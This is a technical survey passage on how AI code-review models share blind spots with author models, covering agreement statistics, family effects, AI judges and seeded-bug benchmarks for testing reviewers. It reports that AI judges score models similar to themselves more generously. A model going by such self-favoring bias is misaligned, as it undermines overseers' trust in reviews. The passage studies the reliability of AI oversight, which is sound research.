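Voting mostly removed the errors that only one version made. The worst version alone accounts for 218 of the 387 average failures, and two correct versions can always outvote it. But if two of the three versions in a group share the circle error, they outvote the correct one, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

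Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts per combination. The researchers analyzed only the solutions that passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs of solutions to a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 71.8% did. Their calculation of how often failures would coincide by chance also treats all tests as equally hard, a limitation they acknowledged. Analyzing the edge cases separately only partly corrects for this.

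They also measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost to shared failures. The average reliability of a solution was 0.88, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, the share was only 24%. With three solutions, the shares were 43% overall and 27% for a single model, and each of the 12 models gained more from being combined with other models than with more copies of itself.

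This agrees with the Littlewood–Miller model. Exactly the same tests are hard for every copy of one model, while the tests that are hard for two different models only partly overlap. But the best mixed pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the strongest model alone. A team might do better to use the best model it can get than to mix models just for variety. The models in this study were mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest ones had the most distinct failures, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models.

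Nogueira and colleagues then read roughly 650 partly correct programs. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, yet most had the same underlying flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Two programs can therefore fail different tests because of the same fault.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written programs with human ones that predate AI coding tools. They used three small mathematical problems from an online programming site, with thousands of human submissions and programs by 14 models in four languages. They paired the programs and counted a failure only if both were wrong on the same input. This resembles code review, in which a defect escapes only if the author makes it and the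 reviewer misses it.

For one problem, called 3n+1, the selected programs failed on average once in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a pair would fail 10,000 times less often than a single program. Pairs of human programs failed 168 times less often, pairs of AI programs about 3,300 times, and pairs of one human and one AI program about 6,300 times. For some selections of programs, the mixed pairs failed even less often than they would if failures were independent, which means the covariance was negative. These extreme results may be unreliable, because few faulty programs remain after such strict selection and a single kind of fault can dominate the figures. On another problem, with programs that failed once in 100,000 inputs, the mixed pairs failed only 407 times less often than a single program, which was still better than 212 times for human pairs and 119 times for AI pairs.

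Mixed pairs had an advantage because human and AI programs tended to fail on different inputs. On 3,725 of the 5,000 inputs for the problem 3n+1, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of the programs by commercial models. On the problem Factors and Factorials, by contrast, the AI programs failed on nearly every input, possibly because of strict rules for the output format. An organization that wants to sort its tasks by difficulty therefore needs to know which tasks are hard for the author model and which are hard for the reviewer model, and it can't rely on what its engineers find hard to tell it this.

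### Does review by the same family add almost nothing?

Critics of AI code review sometimes argue that it adds almost nothing when the author and reviewer come from the same model family, because they have the same blind spots. In *Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) developed a careful version of this argument for reviewers that work without an executable specification, meaning examples of required behavior that a computer can run as tests. Zietsman called such review circular because the reviewer compares the code with itself and not with what the customer wanted, but explicitly denied that AI review is worthless.

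The first premise, that models of the same family share their architecture, training data and training goals, is broadly true. It is less clear that they must therefore have the same blind spots, or that models from different families don't. Nogueira and colleagues found some support for shared blind spots, since copies of one model shared more failures than different models did. But Zietsman's own test of four reviewers shows that family can be an unreliable guide to what a reviewer will miss. Each reviewer examined five functions five times, and each function contained one planted error that broke a rule of some specialist field. The table gives the number of runs in which each reviewer found the error.

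| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in the gas industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and OpenAI's Codex had identical scores, which shows that reviewers from different families can miss the same errors. Reviewers from one family can also miss different ones. Amazon Q ran an earlier Claude model, yet it missed the ship-number error every time while Claude always found it. Five functions are far too few to estimate the effect of family.

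The next step in the argument, that shared blind spots make review worthless, is the weakest. Zietsman relied on a result about combining classifiers, that two with the same blind spots miss about as much together as either does alone. That result fits two reviewers of the same code better than it fits an author and a reviewer. If an author fails a task only half the time, a reviewer with the same weakness may still notice the error in a fresh session.

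In the worked example, suppose the reviewer is as weak as the author on every task, so that μ equals θ. It then misses 2% of the defects in easy tasks and 50% of those in hard ones. In total, it misses about 254 of the 680 defects, or 37%, and catches the rest. The review would catch nothing only if errors were all-or-nothing, meaning that the author always failed certain tasks and the reviewer always missed the defects in them. Some errors may be like that. Claude stated the swapped values as the correct aviation rule in all five of its runs on the fuel-reserve function. But if errors were generally all-or-nothing, voting among copies of one model would gain nothing, and Nogueira and colleagues found that it captured about a quarter of the possible gain.

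Zietsman's other experiments are also evidence against the strong conclusion. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, in every run. It succeeded in 19 of 25 runs on five errors that broke conventions in fields like insurance and finance. It always missed one of these, a function that estimated interest rates by a method that bond markets don't use. None of these experiments measured a conditional miss rate, though, because Zietsman planted the errors and nobody knows if Claude would have made them as an author.

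The premise about missing specifications is much stronger. In the first run of the experiment on specialist conventions, the comments in the code happened to state the correct convention. Zietsman realized that the reviewer was checking the code against those comments and replaced them with neutral ones. A reviewer can't notice that code violates a rule it has never seen, as with the 60-second limit in the Elephant-Goldfish example. But that problem has little to do with model family. All four reviewers missed the error in the diagnosis codes in all 20 runs, and a reviewer with completely independent errors would miss it too if it didn't know the rule.

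Executable specifications caught every planted error in all three experiments. Zietsman noted that this comparison was unfair, because the tests were written to target errors whose location was already known. In ordinary work, someone has to think of the right test before anyone knows about the defect. The experiments are good evidence for giving the reviewer the requirements and turning the important ones into tests. They don't show that review by a model from the same family adds almost nothing beyond that.

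### Why shared failures in writing are only indirect evidence about reading

The multi-version experiments all measured failures when two authors write the same program. They provide evidence about E[θ_A·θ_B], where both functions describe failures in writing. The escape rate in code review is E[θ_A·μ_B], where μ_B describes how often model B misses defects when it reads code. Mathematically, μ_B need not be related to θ_B.

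A model could easily be better at reviewing code than at writing it. An author has to get every detail right, while a reviewer only has to find one error and can run the code on awkward inputs. A model that would have used the wrong circle itself might still try three points that are almost in a line and see the program fail. Reviewing can also be harder than writing, because a reviewer that would have interpreted the task correctly on its own might accept a wrong interpretation when the code is written as if it were obvious.

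The two kinds of study also differ in what they measure. Knight and Leveson counted wrong outputs on single inputs, all for one task, while a reviewer gives a verdict on a whole change. If two programs fail on different inputs, their failures don't count as coincident, but both programs are defective and a reviewer might approve both. Of the 27 student programs, 21 failed at least one test, but the overlap between their failures doesn't show how many of those 21 a reviewer would have approved.

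The evidence is more direct for reviews in which the reviewer model writes its own solution to the task, runs both programs on many inputs and investigates any difference. A defect escapes this kind of review if both programs give the same wrong outputs. Ron and colleagues' data cover 48 versions, 21 of which failed at least once. When each of those 21 is paired with each of the other 47, the second version fails on exactly the same tests as the first in about a quarter of the pairs, so a comparison would probably have shown no difference. In the rest, at least one of the million tests would have exposed a disagreement, but someone would still have had to work out which program was wrong.

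## Agreement and correlation statistics

Researchers have several statistics for how much two models' errors overlap, and the same results can look like strong dependence by one statistic and weak dependence by another. A table with four cells is enough to calculate all the common ones. Suppose reviewer models A and B each read the same 1,000 defective changes, with these invented results:

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
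|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| **A catches** | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A's miss rate, p_A, is 30%, and B's, p_B, is 20%. The share of defects that both miss, p_AB, is 15%.

### Six statistics from one table

| Statistic | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 1 − p_A − p_B + 2·p_AB | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.47 |
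| Phi coefficient | (p_AB − p_A·p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B)) | 0.49 |
| Double-fault rate | p_AB | 15% |
| Jaccard overlap of findings | defects both catch / defects at least one catches | 76% |
| Observed / expected joint misses | p_AB / (p_A·p_B) | 2.5 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of changes on which the two verdicts match. It is a poor measure of shared errors because two highly accurate reviewers agree on nearly every change just by being right.

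*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If A and B were independent, they would both miss 6% of the defects and both catch 56%, so they would agree on 62%. They agree on 80%, which is 18 percentage points above chance out of a possible 38, so kappa is 0.47.

The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, here "A misses" and "B misses". It is zero when the reviewers are independent, and it can reach 1 only if their miss rates are equal. In the example, its maximum is 0.76, which it would reach if A missed every defect that B misses. Dividing the actual value by this maximum gives 0.64.

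The *double-fault rate* is the share of defects that both reviewers miss. Of the six statistics, it is the most useful for a team that merges a change only when both reviewers approve, because it is the pair's combined miss rate. It doesn't show whether the reviewers share blind spots or are just weak.

The *Jaccard overlap* of findings is 650/850, or 76%. It leaves out the defects that both reviewers missed, so it can be calculated in everyday use, when nobody knows how many there were, but it can't reveal those shared misses. If both reviewers had missed another 1,000 defects, the overlap would still be 76%. A high overlap therefore doesn't indicate that the reviews were complete. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents' findings overlapped far more with each other than with the bugs maintainers fixed. A low overlap can also be misleading, because one model may report different bugs each time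 it runs. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) gives this as a reason not to assume that model family explains the findings that only one of two models reported.

The *ratio of observed to expected joint misses* is the easiest statistic to explain. Here it is 2.5, meaning that the two reviewers miss the same defect 2.5 times as often as independent reviewers would. The comparisons of observed and expected failures among student and AI programs used the same kind of ratio.

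None of these statistics shows whether an overlap could be due to chance. To test this for pairs of programs, Nogueira and colleagues divided the difference between observed and expected joint failures by its standard deviation under independence. For the two reviewers, this z-score is (150 − 60)/5.8, or 15.5. With 100 defects in the same proportions, it would be 4.9. A large z-score is strong evidence of some dependence, but not of strong dependence, because the score also grows with sample size.

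### How accuracy changes the numbers

Suppose a stronger pair of reviewers reads the 1,000 changes. The new A misses only 20 defects. The new B misses 10 of those and 70 of the 980 that A catches. In both pairs, B misses half of the defects that A misses and one in 14 of those that A catches, so by this standard the dependence hasn't changed. The next table compares both pairs with independent reviewers who have the same miss rates.

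| Statistic | Dependent, miss rates 30% and 20% | Dependent, 2% and 8% | Independent, 30% and 20% | Independent, 2% and 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Double-fault rate | 15% | 1% | 6% | 0.16% |
| Jaccard overlap of findings | 76% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Observed / expected joint misses | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1 | 1 |

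Raw agreement and Jaccard overlap mostly reflect accuracy, and the strong independent reviewers agree more often than the weak dependent ones. Kappa, phi and the ratio all correctly indicate independence at both levels of accuracy, but they change in different directions across the dependent pairs. Kappa and phi fall by more than half from the weak pair to the strong one, while the ratio rises from 2.5 to 6.25.

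The ratio has more room to rise when misses are rare. Its maximum is 1 divided by the larger miss rate, or 3.3 for the weak pair and 12.5 for the strong one. Phi and the ratio are both valid, but "the same dependence" has no single definition once the miss rates change, so a claim that newer models' errors are more correlated than older ones' means little unless it names the statistic. If a paper publishes the four counts, readers can calculate whichever statistic they need.

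### Why the formulas fail for an author and its reviewer

The same formulas may be misleading for an author model and its reviewer if we count the author as wrong when its code has a defect and the reviewer as wrong when its verdict is incorrect.

In a sample made only of defective code, the author is always wrong. A correlation describes how two things vary together, and the author's result doesn't vary, so phi is zero divided by zero. Some other formulas produce a number, but it is meaningless. If the reviewer misses 30% of the defects, the expected rate of joint errors is 100% × 30%, which equals the observed rate, so the ratio of observed to expected is 1. Chance agreement also equals observed agreement, so kappa is 0. These values would normally indicate no dependence, but here they are the same whether the reviewer misses 1% or 99% of this author's defects.

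Adding the author's correct code makes phi computable but no more useful, because a reviewer whose verdicts contain no information about the code can still get the highest or lowest possible value. A reviewer that approves everything is wrong about exactly the changes that the author got wrong, so its errors have a correlation of +1 with the author's. If it rejects everything, it is wrong about exactly the changes that the author got right, and the correlation is −1.

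Ordinary reviewers have the same problem in a milder form. With a defect rate d, a conditional miss rate m and a false rejection rate f, both models are wrong on a share d·m of the changes, and the reviewer is wrong on d·m + (1 − d)·f. The covariance of their errors is therefore:

d·m − d·(d·m + (1 − d)·f) = d(1 − d)(m − f)

The sign of phi depends only on whether m is larger than f, that is, on whether the reviewer is lenient or strict. With a defect rate of 10%, a reviewer with m = 30% and f = 10% has a phi of 0.18. One with m = 10% and f = 30% has a phi of −0.13, although its approval is stronger evidence that the code is correct. Phi is zero for a reviewer that tosses a coin, and also for one that makes each kind of error only 1% of the time. A negative phi therefore shows that a reviewer is strict, but doesn't prove that it is independent.

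Leniency can also create a correlation between two reviewers' errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes are defective, and each reviewer misses 60% of the defective changes and rejects 5% of the correct ones. Even if the reviewers' errors are independent within each group, they have a phi of 0.36 over all 1,000 changes, because both reviewers make most of their errors on the defective ones. Researchers should therefore calculate the statistics separately for defective and correct code. A positive value may still reflect only the difficulty covariance, which arises when the same defects are hard for both reviewers.

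Which statistics make sense depends on the data:

| Data | What they can show |
|---|---|
| Two models write solutions to the same tasks | How far their errors as authors overlap, by any of the statistics except the overlap of findings |
| Two or more reviewers read the same defects | How far their misses overlap, by any of the statistics |
| One reviewer reads one author's defects | The conditional miss rate, but no correlation |
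| One reviewer reads one author's correct and defective code | The conditional miss rate and the false rejection rate; a correlation adds only a mixture of these and the defect rate |

For a single author and reviewer, the lack of a correlation is no great loss, because the conditional miss rate answers the question directly.

### CAPA, a similarity measure for language models

Much of the evidence on correlated errors in language models comes from multiple-choice tests, where two models can choose different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure for this case, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

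They started from *error consistency*, which researchers had used to compare image classifiers with people. It has the same form as kappa, but it compares whether the models are right, not which answers they give. Two models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, and error consistency measures agreement beyond that. However, it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores how confident the models are, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts the same as one that is 99% sure. CAPA changes both parts of the calculation:

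1. *Observed agreement.* For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and add up the products. This is the chance that they would pick the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. Then average over all questions.
2. *Chance agreement.* Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. Two independent models agree on the correct answer with probability p̄₁·p̄₂. They are both wrong with probability (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂). If wrong answers spread evenly over the other options, the models then agree one time in k − 1 on a question with k options.
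3. *CAPA* = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

Goel and colleagues illustrated this with two questions that each have two options. The first option is correct on question 1, and the second is correct on question 2.

| | Model 1's probabilities | Model 2's probabilities | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | **0.9**, 0.1 | **0.7**, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Question 2 | 0.8, **0.2** | 0.6, **0.4** | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

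(Bold marks the correct option.) Observed agreement is 0.61. Both models give the correct answer an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45², or about 0.51, and CAPA is 0.21. Both models favor the first option each time, so they are right and wrong together, and error consistency is 1, the maximum. Kappa is zero divided by zero, which Goel and colleagues recorded as 0.

One experiment used CAPA, a measure of similarity between models, to test whether AI judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. CAPA was calculated from answers to a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to more similar models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could reflect accuracy, because a model that is usually right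 will resemble a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

This is close to what happens in code review, since the judge had to decide from its own knowledge whether another model's work was right. The effect also appeared across model families, which suggests that a reviewer from another company can be biased too. But the study shows only a correlation. Goel and colleagues noted that proving causation would require a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. The scores also combine the correct and wrong answers that the judge accepted, so they don't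 give a miss rate.

In a second analysis, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend. If the trend continues, a better author model would make fewer errors, but a better reviewer would share a larger proportion of them. The models date from early 2025 or before, so it isn't clear that the trend has continued.

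### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They calculated it for every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
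| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% figure leaves out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so it doesn't mean that a second model repeats 60% of the first model's errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the figures from the same study as a share of all questions. On average, two models gave the same wrong answer on 9.2% of HELM questions and 17.7% of Hugging Face leaderboard questions.

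Random choice is also a low baseline for agreement. If one of three wrong answers is so implausible that no model picks it, independent models that choose at random between the other two will agree half the time rather than a third. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure doesn't correct for some wrong answers being closer to the truth than others, or for some questions being harder.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, after controlling for the other factors in their analysis. On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect than company did, with agreement rising by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. Models from different companies are also not necessarily different.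 Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

They also graded models using another model's answers as the answer key. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company as the judge, because any wrong answer that matched the judge's own was marked correct. A reviewer that solves the task itself and compares results would have the same weakness. Other reviewers may not, since the judge in this test never read any reasoning and so couldn't notice flaws in it.

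In September 2026, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, combined shared failure and shared answers in one measure. They took all cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculated the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This share is the product of two parts:

Same wrong answer, given at least one error = J × E

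J is the Jaccard overlap of two models' errors, or how often both are wrong when at least one is. E, the measure Kim and colleagues used, is how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If two author models have the error counts in the first table, both are wrong on 150 of the 350 tasks that at least one gets wrong, so J is 43%. If E is 60%, the combined measure, J × E, is 26%. A pair with the same E that is rarely wrong on the same tasks should score much lower, and would, because each model could expose most of the other's errors.

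Tieman and Markou corrected for chance with a better baseline than random choice. For each question, they measured how often the wrong answers of all the other models coincided. They found that the wrong answers of two different models coincide up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly across the wrong options. CAPA assumes an even spread, so some of the similarity it measures may come from plausible wrong options that every model tends to choose. Tieman and Markou's correction accounts for such options in E, but their baseline for J assumes that a given model is equally likely to fail every question, so it doesn't account for differences in difficulty between questions.

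They then tried to predict shared errors without test results by using a file compressor to compare 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts. Two responses have a lot of structure in common if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. They removed the part of this measure that response length and character frequencies would predict, which left a score for how differently two models write. Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning.

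The effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22, which shrank to −0.13 and −0.11 when the researchers used stronger models to measure similarity of meaning. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen using this score gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. An organization might use such a score to decide which reviewers to test first, but it would still need to test them because nobody has shown that the score predicts which defects a reviewer misses.

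### Shared error without labels

In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues studied a task closer to approving or flagging code. Two models each judged whether a fixed claim was true, and a *false agreement* occurred when both accepted a false claim. This is the double-fault rate on false claims, and it splits into two parts:

False agreement = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the models accept false claims, and φ is the phi coefficient. In the example with reviewers A and B, the first part (6%) and the second (9%) add up to the 15% of defects that both miss.

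The study covered 15 open-weight models from five families and five sets of claims. Gorbett and colleagues compared the families using *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They repeated the comparison with two types of probe.

| | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
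|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both types of probe but hardly changed how many false claims got past both models, because it reduced only the correlation part of the formula. When Gorbett and colleagues considered only families with several models, that part fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims with mass-mean probes, while the part that comes from the error rates alone stayed at about 5%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models a team picks matters far more than whether they share a family.

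This comparison is good evidence against choosing a reviewer by model family alone, but weaker evidence about how much family matters in code review, because it used probes instead of the models' written verdicts and took its claims from existing datasets. Gorbett and colleagues noted that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that the other wrote, as in code review.

They also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing which claims are true. They paired each claim with its opposite, for example the claim that 61 is less than 72 with the claim that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, so the false agreement rate is at least the share of such pairs. In their example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those.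 This proves a false agreement rate of at least 6%, while the real rate is 10%. The other four cases look the same as correct answers, and no amount of unlabeled data can reveal them.

A similar check might work for code. Testers could take two versions of a program that give different results on an input where the requirement allows only one result, and show them to a reviewer in separate sessions. If the reviewer approves both, it has missed at least one defect, and the testers don't need to know which version is wrong. But a reviewer that consistently approves only the wrong version would pass this check.

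### Why same-answer measures fit code review poorly

Because there are only two verdicts, two reviewers who are both wrong about a change have given the same verdict. Kim and colleagues' measure would therefore always be 100%, whether or not the models are closely related. Tieman and Markou's combined measure reduces to J, the overlap of errors. Goel and colleagues showed that, unless the reviewers also give probabilities, CAPA becomes ordinary error consistency. On a sample made only of defects, error consistency is the same as kappa, so CAPA for reviewers A and B would be 0.47.

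The author model writes a program and the reviewer model judges it, so they don't choose from the same set of answers. A multiple-choice test can show that both models give the same wrong answer, but not that the reviewer would approve code based on that mistake.

Comparing two authors' programs avoids this mismatch but requires deciding when two defects are the same. Nogueira and colleagues found that one misunderstanding can make two programs fail different tests. Two programs can also fail the same test for unrelated reasons. The baseline for chance agreement is also hard to set. For answers without fixed options, Goel and colleagues recommend treating the chance that two independent models give the same wrong answer as almost zero. That is reasonable for arbitrary text, but some programming errors, such as stopping a loop one step too early, are so common that two unrelated authors could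 easily both make them.

Reviewers' comments contain more detail than their verdicts, so researchers can check whether two reviewers raised the same false alarm. They can't do this for misses, because a reviewer that misses a defect leaves no comment on it.

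## Seeded bugs and mutants as test material

Testers can only count misses in code whose defects they already know about, and one way to know about a defect is to insert it. A *seeded bug* is a defect that someone inserts on purpose, and a *mutant* is a seeded bug made by a small mechanical edit, such as swapping one operator for another. Testers can easily make as many seeded bugs as they like. But a miss rate on seeded bugs is only useful if the reviewer model misses the author model's own mistakes about as often.

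### How testers build a seeded benchmark

Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders of $50 or more, and its program checks whether the total is "at least 50". A tester changes the condition to "more than 50", so a customer who spends exactly $50 now pays for shipping. Turning this into a test of a reviewer takes five steps:

1. Start with code that meets its requirement.
2. Insert the defect and write down where it is and what it does.
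3. Run both versions against an oracle, such as a test suite. The original has to pass and the altered version has to fail. Here the suite needs an order of exactly $50, because the two versions agree on every other amount.
4. Show the reviewer one version at a time, without file names or comments that give away the answer.
5. Count an approval of the altered version as a miss and a flag on the original as a false rejection.

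The original code is the control for the version with the seeded defect. The two versions share a requirement and nearly all their code, so a reviewer that flags both has probably reacted to something other than the defect.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how coding agents repair flagged code, used 30 pull requests to open-source projects, 25 with planted defects and 5 without. One type of defect was a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. For each defect, the researchers wrote an automatic check before opening the pull request and confirmed that it found the defect in the new code but not in the original code. Writing the check first matters because a tester who writes it afterwards may adjust it to fit what the agents did.

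*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a benchmark with many more controls. The pipeline writes its own analysis tools, and its developers tested whether automated checks and an AI reviewer would stop bad ones. They planted 65 defects and prepared 69 changes without defects. Four of the errors, including a confusion of degrees with radians, appeared in two versions, one with a test that exposed the error and one with a test that missed it. The tests stopped all four exposed errors, so only the versions whose tests missed the error provided evidence about the reviewer.

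Forty-seven defects got past the automated checks. Eight models each caught between 31 and 46 of them and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls, which had no planted defects. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects and also rejected the most controls. But most of the objections that it and two other GPT models raised to the controls identified real weaknesses in the tests or code. Some "false rejections" in a seeded benchmark are therefore correct, because controls can contain unplanned defects.

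### Mutants made by rules and by language models

Rule-based tools make mutants by applying a fixed list of edits wherever they fit. They are fast, but most of their mutants are easy to catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) compares mutmut, a rule-based tool for Python, with five language models asked to insert subtle bugs into short programs. The table shows the share of mutants that passed each task's ordinary tests, used as a first filter, but failed a much larger set, used as the oracle.

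| Source of the mutants | HumanEval tasks | MBPP tasks |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Language models that did not see the ordinary tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Language models that saw the ordinary tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |

Kiele and colleagues wanted to find gaps in test suites, but their result also matters for testing reviewers, which mostly see defects that the tests missed. The tests missed only about one in twenty of the rule-based mutants. A benchmark that includes the rest therefore mostly measures how well a reviewer finds bugs that would never have reached it. A tester can avoid this by discarding every mutant that the project's own tests catch.

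A mutant that passes the tests isn't necessarily similar to a real bug. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) used the Ochiai coefficient to measure similarity by the tests that two bugs fail. The coefficient is the number of tests that both bugs fail, divided by the square root of the product of their failure counts. If a mutant fails 4 tests, a real bug fails 9, and 3 of these are the same, the coefficient is 3/√36, or 0.5. It is 1 when both fail exactly the same tests.

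Their method, SMART, searches a collection of 130,000 real bugs for ones in similar code and shows them to a language model as examples. They also trained most of the models on mutants that resembled real bugs. On 1,991 Java bugs, the average coefficient was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for an earlier method based on language models. This is still far from 1. The coefficient also doesn't measure whether the mutants are as hard to notice as real bugs, because two bugs that make the same tests fail can look very different to a reviewer reading the code.

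### Mutants that change nothing

An edit that doesn't change what a program does produces an *equivalent mutant*. For example, if a loop counts up from 0 in steps of 1 and stops when the counter equals 10, changing the condition to "at least 10" has no effect. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs always behave the same is undecidable.

Kiele and colleagues cited estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent, while Wang and colleagues considered the share negligible in practice. Even 5% would seriously distort a test of a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of real defects and correctly approves every equivalent mutant. If 5% of the mutants are equivalent, its measured miss rate will be 6.9%, more than three times the true rate.

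Testers can exclude mutants that behave the same as the original code by keeping only those that fail the oracle's tests, since a failed test normally proves that the behavior changed. This also removes real defects that the tests don't reach. The remaining set may therefore be too easy, because defects that escape a large test suite often matter only in unusual situations.

### Bugs inserted by people

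The best-known early use of inserted bugs to test AI code reviewers is OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to point out errors in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated whether each one had caught the bug.

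McAleese and colleagues used inserted bugs for practical reasons. Many of ChatGPT's answers had no serious error, and contractors often struggled to tell whether a critique of unaltered code was right. They agreed with each other more when they had a description of a known bug.

The researchers also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs more subtle, but choosing bugs that one model tends to miss will exaggerate that model's miss rate, and probably those of similar models, relative to other reviewers.

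The researchers also tested the critics on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made without tampering and a person had noticed. Raters preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on the natural errors, but in more than 80% on the inserted bugs. One likely reason is that the natural errors were easier for people, since a person had already found each one. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average. Seeded bugs are therefore not always easier than natural ones, because their difficulty depends on who made them and which ones the testers kept.

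### Matching a finding to the planted defect

A reviewer can flag a defective program for the wrong reason, such as negative totals in the shipping example. The flag still blocks the change, but the defect will remain if the author model fixes only the problem the reviewer cited.

Mahmud checked all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts in RTLReviewBench, the benchmark of hardware designs, and found that the reviewer had identified the real defect in 94% of them. The exceptions came mostly from weak reviewers. Of the buggy modules, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. Its miss rate is therefore 26% if any flag counts as a catch, or 59% if the explanation must also be correct.

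Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026, *Bigger Isn't Always Better*) matched findings automatically by first comparing the file, the line numbers (within five lines) and the type of problem. This settled about 70% of cases, and a language model judged the rest. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which uses bugs from real projects, relies on a panel of language models instead.

Such judges can be biased. In Mahmud's check, two judge models rated explanations from their own model family more favorably, in one case by up to 9 percentage points. This would be especially harmful in a study of own-error excess, the extra difficulty a model may have with its own errors, because a lenient judge could make a model look better at reviewing than it is. Mahmud used judges from different companies, a third model to settle disagreements, and a person to check every explanation that the judges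 called false.

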